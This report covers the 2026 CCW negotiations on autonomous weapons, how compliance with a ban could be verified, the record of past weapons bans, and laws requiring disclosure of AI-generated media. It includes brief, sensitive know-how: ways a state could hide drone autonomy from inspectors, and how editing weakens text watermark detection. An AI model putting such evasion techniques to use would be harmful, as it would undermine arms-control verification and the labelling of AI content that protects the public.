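The two texts differ most on drones that find and attack people. Under the December draft, the government that owns such a drone would judge whether it could tell a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier. If the government was confident that it could, it could approve the drone after tests that no outsider had seen. The ICRC's version would ban these drones regardless of how well they could make those distinctions.

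### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

At the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the CCW's members had to decide what to do with the September text. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision by objecting.

There were two proposals for a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a finished draft in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

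Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. The wording then changed over the week, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, some states had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
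3. On Friday afternoon, a new version offered a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with new rules only "where appropriate".
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised that the instrument would be binding.
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Russia had reportedly objected to both.

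The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. It will then recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service. That decision will need consensus too. The group's mandate does not require the instrument to prohibit anything, so a document that restated the laws of war and added advice on testing would fulfil the mandate.

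The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The result commits every member, including Russia, to work on a text with a deadline. But the group had already spent three years producing elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and the new mandate also leaves open what kind of instrument it will be.

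### Who wants a treaty?

The United States still considers the laws of war sufficient and prefers something closer to guidelines. According to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, a senior diplomat said the US position had hardened over six months. American delegates nevertheless praised the definition agreed in September and asked for more meetings, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. That approach could produce useful guidance, but the armies that most need restraint could ignore it.

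Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or bans. It claims that autonomous weapons can reduce violations of the laws of war, and that each state should decide how humans control its own weapons. It also opposes moving the talks out of the current forum, where it has a veto.

China's statement was the hardest to interpret. China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not call for a binding treaty. The ban it proposed in 2022 was very narrow.

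India asked for enough time to continue "deliberations" and for states to compare how they apply the agreed principles. It warned against stigmatising new technology and said that countries face different security conditions. India borders two nuclear-armed rivals, so it has a real reason to avoid limits that they might not keep. One of them, Pakistan, told delegates that the conference's decision would determine whether the convention stayed credible.

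Supporters reply that more discussion would not settle anything. Austria argued that only working towards a concrete result would resolve the disputes left over from September. France would accept a mandate to negotiate but was also willing to compromise on one that everyone could support.

The most widely quoted measure of support is a count of 98 states, which Stop Killer Robots compiled by monitoring countries' positions and published halfway through the conference. The title of its announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, makes a slightly stronger claim than Jurist, which describes the count as including states "open to" negotiating one. There was no vote, and the coalition has an interest in a high number. Its earlier counts also included some countries outside the CCW, so 98 out of 128 may overstate the share of members in favour.

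The trend is probably more reliable than the exact figure. After the September session, the coalition counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Of these, 70 were CCW members, already a majority of the membership.

A larger group, 163 countries, voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons at the United Nations on 29 October 2026, Løvold reports. The General Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes on such resolutions, needs only a majority to pass them. The resolution is not binding, and the gap between 163 and 98 suggests that many governments will vote for action on autonomous weapons without committing themselves to a treaty.

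### Leaving the CCW

The best argument for the consensus rule is that a text is worth more if every major military power has accepted it. Japan told the preparatory meeting that the CCW's value lay partly in having the major players take part. CCW members have previously used the convention to ban a weapon in advance, with a 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

The drawback is that the rules can be no stricter than the most reluctant state will accept. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority can call a conference on a new protocol. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, by consensus, so a single state could probably still block it.

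Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that states should negotiate elsewhere if the CCW failed to open negotiations, and Article 36 wants a forum "where progress cannot be blocked". States have two main alternatives. Willing governments can negotiate a treaty among themselves, as they did on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The UN General Assembly can also start talks or adopt a text by majority vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote in 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on it.

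If no country had a veto, supporters could include the ICRC's ban on targeting people and change "should" to "must". They could also extend the treaty to police forces and border guards, which the CCW does not cover because it deals with armed conflict.

If supporters of a treaty moved the talks outside the CCW, the countries whose weapons worry them most would probably not join. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Some supporters might stay away too. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks outside the CCW, because competing forums could deepen divisions. South Korea and India also objected to splitting the work.

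Losing Russia's signature may matter little, because Russia would probably agree only to a CCW text that adds little to existing law. The stronger reason to keep negotiating in the CCW is that American policy might change before the group finishes in 2028, although Russia could still block a binding protocol by itself.

Governments could also start separate talks in 2027 while attending the expert group. Their capacity to do both is limited, partly because many countries send only a few diplomats to all the disarmament meetings in Geneva. Before the conference, Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it received another mandate like its last one.

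## Would a ban on autonomous weapons be obeyed, and could anyone check?

If 100 countries agreed on a ban outside the CCW, an inspector visiting one of their drone bases might find 500 drones, each with a camera, an explosive and a small computer. Some might need an operator to choose a target, while others might select targets automatically. They would all look the same, because only their software would differ.

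### What an inspector can't see

The physicist Jürgen Altmann supports a ban and thinks its members could check compliance, but in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) he calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone can't attack autonomously. Armed forces would refuse to let foreigners read their control software. Even if they agreed, they could load a different version after the inspectors left. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, acknowledges that even well-written code is hard to interpret, and that a government could obscure or encrypt it.

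The proposed treaty makes compliance harder to check because it would still allow drones that pursue a target their operator has chosen. Such a drone already has a camera, a computer and software for tracking objects, so a programmer might turn it into an autonomous weapon by adding a list of targets and removing the step that waits for the operator.

### Sealed records of human decisions

Altmann and Gubrud proposed in 2013 that inspectors check attacks afterwards instead. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

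1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and the names of the operator and commander. The drone separately records when it fired.
2. Software calculates a *hash* from each recording. This is a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters even one bit of the recording, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from it.
3. An international inspectorate collects the time-stamped codes. The army keeps the recordings.
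4. Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, the inspectorate asks for some of them. It can choose at random or pick attacks that looked suspicious.
5. The inspectorate recalculates the codes. If one doesn't match, someone has changed the recording.

The scheme would catch a government that doctored its recordings or could not show a human command before the shot. It would also show how long an operator looked at each one, which would expose an officer who approved 180 targets an hour.

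It would not by itself reveal an attack that the army never recorded. To find one, inspectors would need an independent count of attacks to compare with the codes. In an invented example, if they traced 400 strikes to one army in a month and the army had filed codes for 360, they could ask about the other 40.

Drones that explode on impact are a bigger problem because they destroy their own recorders. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before the attack, but jamming can cut that link. Altmann accepts that the rules for such weapons still need work. This is a serious gap, since these drones are used in enormous numbers in the war in Ukraine.

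### Inspecting factories and wreckage

Inspectors could also check whether a weapon contains AI chips and which parts of it they control, as *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests. Anti-tamper software could then protect the approved code. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that a drone without such a chip is very probably not autonomous, but a drone with one may still have a human choosing its targets.

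ICRAC (2018), a group of researchers that campaigns for a ban, argues that governments would struggle to hide large programmes. That is plausible when an army trains thousands of soldiers to use autonomous weapons, but less so when a small team writes a software update for drones the army already owns. Kallenborn points out that even hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves.

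Investigators have learned more from wreckage. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes what Ukrainian experts found in the debris from this attack and others in the city.

The drones had no antennas, so no pilot could have been steering them by radio, but they could still have been flying to fixed coordinates. They also carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but these might have been used just for navigation. The strongest evidence was the unencrypted software, which officials said showed the kinds of target the drones had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

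Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence of autonomy, although they come almost entirely from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed the minicomputer model from photographs, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the published pictures do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

A government that wanted to cheat could learn from this case and encrypt the software and fit a useless antenna. Investigators would then have to rely on how the weapons behaved. Altmann and Kallenborn both suggest looking for reactions too fast for a human, or for swarms too large for any plausible number of operators. Those clues would be more likely to reveal heavy use of autonomous weapons than to reveal a single attack.

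### Guidance in the last seconds or choice of target?

With most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine, the pilot chooses what to attack. The pilot marks a target, such as a truck, on a screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the final approach. This is called *terminal guidance*, and Breaking Defense (2025) gives its range as 100 to 1,000 metres. It also reports that of nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance.

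Terminal guidance has since become common on both sides. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found basic AI on every mass-produced version of the Molniya drone, and counted about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025. The standard Molniya follows a moving object that stands out from its background. It can't identify the object, so the operator has to choose it.

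There are far fewer reports of machines choosing their own targets. The table draws on Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026), CSIS and Kramer.

| Case | What the machine reportedly chose | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, mid-2024 | Russian soldiers, once operators had switched on a "Terminator mode" | Unconfirmed; the report appeared two years later |
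| Seven Russian V2U drones, May 2025 | A group of vehicles and civilians away from the planned route | Weak, because V2U drones recovered in June and July still had modems |
| Russian V2U drones, October and November 2025 | Vehicles, infrastructure and people | Stronger: no modem, and a computer able to run recognition software |
| Ukrainian Hornet drones, spring 2026 | Supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front | Unclear whether an operator approves each truck |
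| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Propane tanks at a gas station that operators had chosen | Wreckage and readable software, examined by Ukraine |

Autonomous weapons have therefore probably killed people already, but they account for a tiny share of drone attacks. A CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. Ukraine is testing some fully autonomous systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, cited by Meduza.

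The Zaporizhzhia drone attack also shows that a ban on autonomy might add little in some cases. If the gas station was purely civilian, the attack was already illegal, whether a person or a machine picked the tank. The Insider reports that the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a nearby building. Better navigation might have saved the three victims, but it would not have made the attack legal.

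### Why jamming creates demand for autonomy

A jammer floods a drone's radio frequencies with noise, which cuts off the pilot's commands and the video. One solution is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. CSIS notes that the cable adds weight, which leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight.

Terminal guidance is often a better solution, because once the pilot has marked the target, the drone can hit it even after losing contact. According to Trench Art, terminal guidance became widespread on small Ukrainian drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026.

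But terminal guidance doesn't help if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target. A drone looking for trucks 100 km behind the front may have no connection for most of its flight. If it can choose a truck itself, it doesn't need a connection that the enemy could jam. The makers of Russia's V2U took this approach when they removed its modem in the autumn of 2025. Kramer reports that both armies hunt drone pilots, so autonomy may also save their lives.

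A treaty that permitted terminal guidance would therefore restrict an army least near the front and most on long flights behind it. Governments that oppose a ban are right that it would weaken their armies, but the loss is smaller than it looks if terminal guidance already provides most of the benefit of autonomy.

### What earlier bans achieved

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the most successful precedent. More than 100 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China, and there is no confirmed case of an army using a laser designed to blind people permanently. But the ban is narrow, and it allows lasers that armies want much more, such as those that measure distance or guide bombs.

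The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, have had mixed results. The figures come from ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) and a Danish report, B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026).

| | Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) |
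|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 124 |
| Deaths and injuries in 2025 | 6,929, including unexploded ordnance of other kinds | 1,063 |
| Share who were civilians | About 84% | 87% |
| States that recently used them | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea, Iran | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Thailand, Iran |

Many of the mine victims stepped on weapons that armies had laid years or decades earlier, so the casualties are weak evidence of whether members obey the treaty today. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. In 2025, clearance teams removed another 115,000 from the ground, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, nearly 1.5 million weapons.

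Both treaties have been much less effective with countries that expect a war. By December 2025, 31 states had not joined the mine treaty, and Landmine Monitor (2025) reports extensive use of mines by two of them, Russia and Myanmar. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that new production and acquisition of mines contributed to the casualties in 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began leaving the mine treaty in 2025, citing the security situation in their region, and all five have now left. Lithuania also became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

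Ukraine is still a member of the mine treaty but has used mines, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations until the war ends. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) explains that the suspension is unlawful because the treaty's prohibitions continue to apply in wartime.

### Why nerve gas is easier to inspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent body of international inspectors, which the other bans lack. They visit chemical plants, check members' declarations, and can take samples. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

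Chemical weapons suit this kind of inspection because a large stockpile requires particular ingredients, factories and storage tanks. Nerve gas also leaves traces in soil and in victims' blood, whereas an autonomous drone leaves the same crater as a piloted one. A government can also restore deleted software from a backup in minutes, far faster than it could replace tonnes of destroyed gas.

Even good inspections don't guarantee that governments will obey a ban. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the convention's inspectorate later blamed Syrian forces for several chemical attacks. But those findings gave other governments a firm basis for sanctions. A drone inspectorate could do the same if it could establish who or what had chosen a target.

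Governments have largely stopped agreeing to inspections. Wan, Tefera and colleagues studied 128 arms treaties in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026) and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments agreed on 17 treaties with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

### Which bans succeed?

The law professor Rebecca Crootof identified eight factors that affect whether a weapons ban works, and the American defence think tank CNAS (2022) summarises them. The table applies four of these factors.

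| Feature that favours a ban | Blinding lasers | Mines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes needless suffering or can't distinguish targets | Yes | Yes | Often | Depends on the weapon and the place |
| Has little military value | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Other weapons can do the same job | Yes | Partly | Partly | Less and less, because of jamming |
| The ban can define it clearly | Yes | Yes | Yes, with technical exceptions | Disputed |

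Autonomous weapons do badly here, and worst on military value.

The Red Cross's narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, would be easier to define. It might also be slightly easier to check, since investigators in Zaporizhzhia could tell what kinds of target the drone was looking for. But finding "person" in a drone's software would not prove a violation, because a drone designed to avoid people would also have to recognise them.

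### Would a treaty matter without the major powers?

Wan and colleagues want willing states to go ahead with a treaty without the major powers, as states did on cluster munitions. Those negotiations had a shared goal and a two-year deadline. Wan and colleagues argue that the resulting treaty damages the reputation of any country that uses cluster munitions, whether or not it has joined.

There is some evidence that such treaties influence countries that have not joined them. The United States never joined the mine treaty, yet it used almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop. A manufacturer has less reason to produce a weapon that more than 100 governments have promised not to buy.

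However, the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Stigma seems to restrain governments mainly when they don't badly need the weapon. Its effect on manufacturers would probably be weaker too, because a company could sell countries that had joined the ban the same drone with automatic target selection switched off.

Members could also agree to restrict exports, but the parts are hard to control. CSIS examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American companies had made 57% of the processors, despite years of sanctions. Nvidia says it doesn't sell its Jetson Orin minicomputer in Russia, but resellers stock it widely. Export controls might work better on complete weapons and specialised targeting software than on a minicomputer that students also buy.

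The best argument against joining is the one Finland and Poland made about mines, that a country next to Russia would give up a weapon that Russia was keeping. A treaty of willing states would probably still keep autonomous weapons out of many armies in peacetime and slow their spread to countries that import arms. The treaty would be unlikely to survive a war in which a member feared defeat.

### What about armed groups?

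Non-government armed groups can't join a treaty, and the mine ban has not stopped them from using mines. ABC News reports that they did so in 12 countries in the latest monitoring period. Many of these groups make their own mines.

Autonomous drones could follow the same pattern. Civilian engineers and volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages from foam and plywood, for about $300 each. The V2U drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, an image-recognition program that anyone can download. A capable group could combine similar parts without a government's help.

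A treaty could still make it a crime to build or supply such weapons and require members to guard their stocks. It would also leave fewer finished weapons for groups to capture or buy. That matters because a factory-made drone with tested software is probably more dangerous than a home-made one.

### Might machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Kramer reports that some experts would require AI in weapons, not just allow it. An artillery shell can't detect what it is about to hit, while a drone with a camera could recognise a school bus and turn away. Humans also make mistakes. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. Wan and colleagues cite an investigation that blamed out-of-date data in an AI targeting system that the people involved had relied on.

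A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented that attack, because people approved the target. But the attack is a weak argument for giving machines more control, since an autonomous weapon using the same data might have hit the same school.

Whether machines err less depends on what they are compared with. An autonomous drone may well be safer than an unguided shell but worse than a drone with a careful pilot. The total harm also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pilots carry out 1,000 attacks and wrongly hit civilians in 5% of them, while machines err in only 3% but are so cheap that the army carries out 4,000 attacks. The machines would hit civilians 120 times and the pilots 50 times.

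A treaty could keep much of the safety benefit of autonomous software by letting it cancel an attack but not start one. For example, an operator would choose a truck as the target, and the drone would turn away if it detected children beside the truck. Armies could adopt that rule without waiting for proof that machines choose targets better than people do.

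## Which laws require AI-generated media to be disclosed, and how?

An inspector can't see whether a drone chooses its own targets, and a viewer often can't see whether a model made a video. The video is the easier problem for lawmakers, because the company whose tool makes it can mark the file at that moment. Disclosure laws build on this and place duties on up to three parties:

- *Marking*: the company that offers the AI tool puts a signal in the output that software can read.
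- *Labelling*: the person or company that publishes the content tells the audience that AI made it.
- *Carrying*: the platform that distributes the content keeps the mark and shows users what it contains.

Suppose an advertising agency makes a video with an AI tool and posts it on a social network. If the law only requires the tool maker to mark the file, viewers won't learn that the video is AI-generated unless they check the file themselves. If it only requires the agency to label the video, a dishonest agency can leave out the label without anyone knowing. If the platform must also read the tool maker's mark, it can tell viewers the video is AI-generated even when the agency doesn't, provided the mark is still there.

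### How a mark gets into a file

A *watermark* is part of the content itself. In an image, the tool changes many pixels very slightly, in a pattern that a matching detector recognises. Text has no pixels to adjust, so one common method changes the choice of words:

1. Before writing each word, the model calculates how likely every possible next word is.
2. A secret key, combined with the preceding words, splits the vocabulary into two halves, called green and red.
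3. The tool makes the green words slightly more likely. Where "big" and "large" would do equally well, it tends to pick the green one.
4. A detector with the same key later counts the green words in a suspicious text.

An ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words. Suppose the detector finds 140, a count that fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts would reach by chance. If an editor rewrites half the text, the count might drop to 120, which about 0.3% of ordinary texts would reach by chance. That rate is too high to accuse anyone based on the count alone.

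*Provenance metadata* is a signed record attached to the file. The best-known standard is C2PA, from an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. It works roughly like this:

1. The tool writes a record of which program made the image and when. Editing programs can add later changes.
2. The tool calculates a hash of the image, the same kind of short code that could protect recordings of drone attacks, and adds it to the record.
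3. The company signs the record with a private digital key.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has altered the image or the record, the check fails.

Metadata can hold much more information than a watermark and is hard to forge, but a screenshot does not include it. A good watermark usually survives a screenshot.

People can recognize a visible label without software. It can be a word or icon on a picture, or a spoken notice before a recording. The publisher can add it by hand, or a platform can add it automatically after reading a hidden mark.

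### Five laws and three duties

| Law | Tool maker | Publisher | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Hidden mark and a way to check it | Visible label on deepfakes and some text | No duty under this article |
| California AI Transparency Act | Hidden mark and a free checking tool | No duty | From 2027, must show provenance data and not strip it |
| China's labelling measures | Visible label and hidden mark | Must declare AI content when posting it | Must look for marks and label the content |
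| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Notice to users and labels on output | No duty for ordinary users of AI tools | No separate duty |
| India's amended IT rules | Visible label and embedded metadata | Must declare AI content on large platforms | Large platforms must check declarations and label the content |

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark the images, audio, video and text their systems generate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts, explain the details. A hidden mark isn't enough by itself, because the company must also make sure that people who come across the content can check it. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as this is technically feasible.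 "Robust" means that detection still works after ordinary editing and deliberate attacks.

The duty does not cover computer code, very short text such as image captions, or standard editing. Spelling corrections and AI translations need no mark, but AI summaries do. Open-source systems are not exempt, although the developer of a model that isn't yet a complete system is only encouraged to help meet the duty.

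Professional users have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The label must appear by the time the audience first sees or hears the content. People must be able to notice it without special software, so a publisher can't rely on the tool maker's hidden mark.

The labelling duty covers only professional use, which leaves a large gap. For example, the European Commission says it does not apply to individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. It does apply to someone who regularly earns money from such videos. A private individual and a paid influencer could therefore post identical deepfakes under different rules, even if the private individual reached more people.

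Platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duty under Article 50, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks. The Digital Services Act separately requires the very largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure.

A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. The Commission published the final version in June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted it as adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). A March draft asked signatories to combine signed metadata with a watermark, which makes sense because the two fail in different circumstances. Companies that don't sign can use a single technique if it meets all four requirements, but that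 will be hard with metadata alone because a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

The dates are easy to confuse because the EU changed some of them a few days before they took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI but gave much less extra time for disclosure. The table follows Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

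| Duty | Start under the original Act | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Hidden marks, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Visible labels on deepfakes and public-interest text | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The extension for older systems has therefore just expired, and every generative system covered by the article must now mark its output. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, notes that publishers don't have to label content published before the start date.

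National authorities can fine a large company up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same maximum as under the Act's systemic-risk rules. Enforcement may be uneven at first because member states had been slow to set up the necessary governance, as EU legislators acknowledged in the omnibus.

### California

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and has amended it twice. The first amendment, in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), moved the Act's start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers. The second, in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), took effect on 30 September 2026 and rewrote the rules for makers of AI tools.

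The law now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use. Until September it covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. The producer must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but text is exempt. The disclosure contains the producer's name, the system and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the content or only altered it. The producer must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure, or direct users to someone else's.

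Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that SB 1000 removed an earlier duty to offer users a visible label, because legislators worried that visible and hidden information might conflict. A Californian who watches an AI-generated video may therefore see no sign of its origin.

Platform rules that take effect on 1 January 2027 should partly fix this. Social networks, search engines, file-sharing services and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users will have to look for provenance data, show users what it indicates and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible.

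The duties of tool makers and platforms do not match. A tool maker's disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which favours watermarks. But platforms need only look for data that follows widely adopted specifications from a standards body, which at present favours metadata. If a user uploads a screenshot that has lost its metadata but still contains a company's own watermark, the platform may have no duty to look for it. Tool makers and platforms could fix this by agreeing on a standard for watermarks.

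Also from January, sites that offer models for download must not knowingly offer one that leaves out the disclosures. This is one of the few rules on AI media that directly affect open-weight models. Read strictly, it would require hosting sites to remove older image generators that add no marks. It would do little to stop someone from downloading a compliant model and deleting the code that adds the watermark.

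From 2028, camera makers' new devices must also embed a record of the device and the time by default, where technically feasible, and let users choose whether to include it. This helps an honest photographer prove that a picture came from a camera.

Penalties are $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court counted one violation a day, a company that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million. Only public lawyers, such as the attorney general or a city attorney, can sue. Video games made entirely by their publishers are exempt, and so are systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities, until 2029.

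### China, South Korea and India

China has the most complete disclosure rules. Its measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, according to *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Tool makers must add a visible or audible label where content might confuse the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. An accompanying standard lets audio carry a short rhythm, Morse code for "AI", instead of a spoken notice.

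Platforms then sort what people upload:

1. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
2. If there is no metadata but the user declares that AI made it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
3. If there is neither but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected.

This system allows for uncertainty, which is an advantage over a simple yes or no. Companies adapted quickly. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that the video platform Douyin was among those that introduced compliance measures, and that Zhipu AI's chatbot adds a disclaimer to text that users copy.

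The measures forbid anyone from maliciously tampering with labels. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the tool maker must explain the user's duty to label it and must keep a log for at least six months. The measures leave penalties to other laws.

The log and the number in each item's metadata could help officials trace who made it. This would help them investigate fraud, but it could also endanger dissidents. The European Commission, by contrast, tells companies not to process information about a creator for the purpose of marking content.

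South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). It requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that a product uses it and to label the output. Realistic images, audio and video need a notice or label that users can clearly recognise. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that the law excludes people who only receive AI products or services, so an ordinary customer who posts a deepfake has no duty under the act.

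The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes it as applying to companies that fail to give advance notice or disobey a corrective order. A company that fails to label a deepfake would apparently receive an order first and be fined only if it disobeyed. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says South Korea is also generally holding back fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life.

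India amended its information technology rules in February 2026, effective on the 20th. The amendments cover synthetic images, audio and video that people would probably mistake for a real person or event, but not text. Services that let people make such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic uploads.

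The Indian rules exempt routine editing, and documents or training material made in good faith. An earlier draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the final rules require only that they be prominent. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled content through can lose its *safe harbour*, the legal immunity it normally has for what users post. This is the main sanction, and for a large platform it could cost far more than a Korean fine. The risk also gives platforms good reason to label anything doubtful, including real footage.

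### Three cases

The same content can need a label in one place but not in another. The table covers items published by a business, and leaves out election laws and bans on particular fakes.

| Place | News article drafted by AI, checked by an editor | Advertisement with an invented actor | Satirical video of a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No visible label if the review was substantive | Visible label | Disclosure that doesn't spoil the work |
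| California | Nothing | Hidden mark | Hidden mark |
| New York | Nothing yet; a bill would require a disclaimer | Conspicuous disclosure | Nothing under the advertising law |
| China | Declaration and label | Declaration and label | Declaration and label |
| South Korea | AI company labels its output | AI company labels its output | AI company labels its output, discreetly if it is art |
| India | Nothing | Visible label | Visible label |

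### The news article

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, publishers don't have to disclose AI-generated text that has gone through human review or editorial control, if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a newspaper in Lyon might ask a model to draft a story on the city budget. If an editor checks the figures against the budget, rewrites two paragraphs and approves the story, the newspaper doesn't have to tell its readers that AI was used. The AI company must still mark the text its model produced.

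Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), an analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines, concludes that the exception requires substantive oversight and clear accountability, and that merely having a human "check" the text does not qualify. An editor who approved 60 stories an hour, like the officer who approves 180 targets, would have little time for substantive oversight. A newspaper that wants to use the exception would be wise to record who reviewed what.

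The exception covers only text. If the newspaper illustrates the story with a realistic AI picture of the mayor at a meeting that never happened, the picture needs a label even if the editor checked it carefully. The European Commission also counts a news podcast that uses cloned voices of its regular presenters as a deepfake.

The exception removes the duty to label from nearly every outlet with a working newsroom. The duty then applies mostly to websites that publish AI text without an editor, and those are probably the least likely to label anything. Publishers can reasonably argue that readers care whether a story is true and who is responsible for it, not which software wrote the first draft, and newspapers have never labelled stories that began as a press release.

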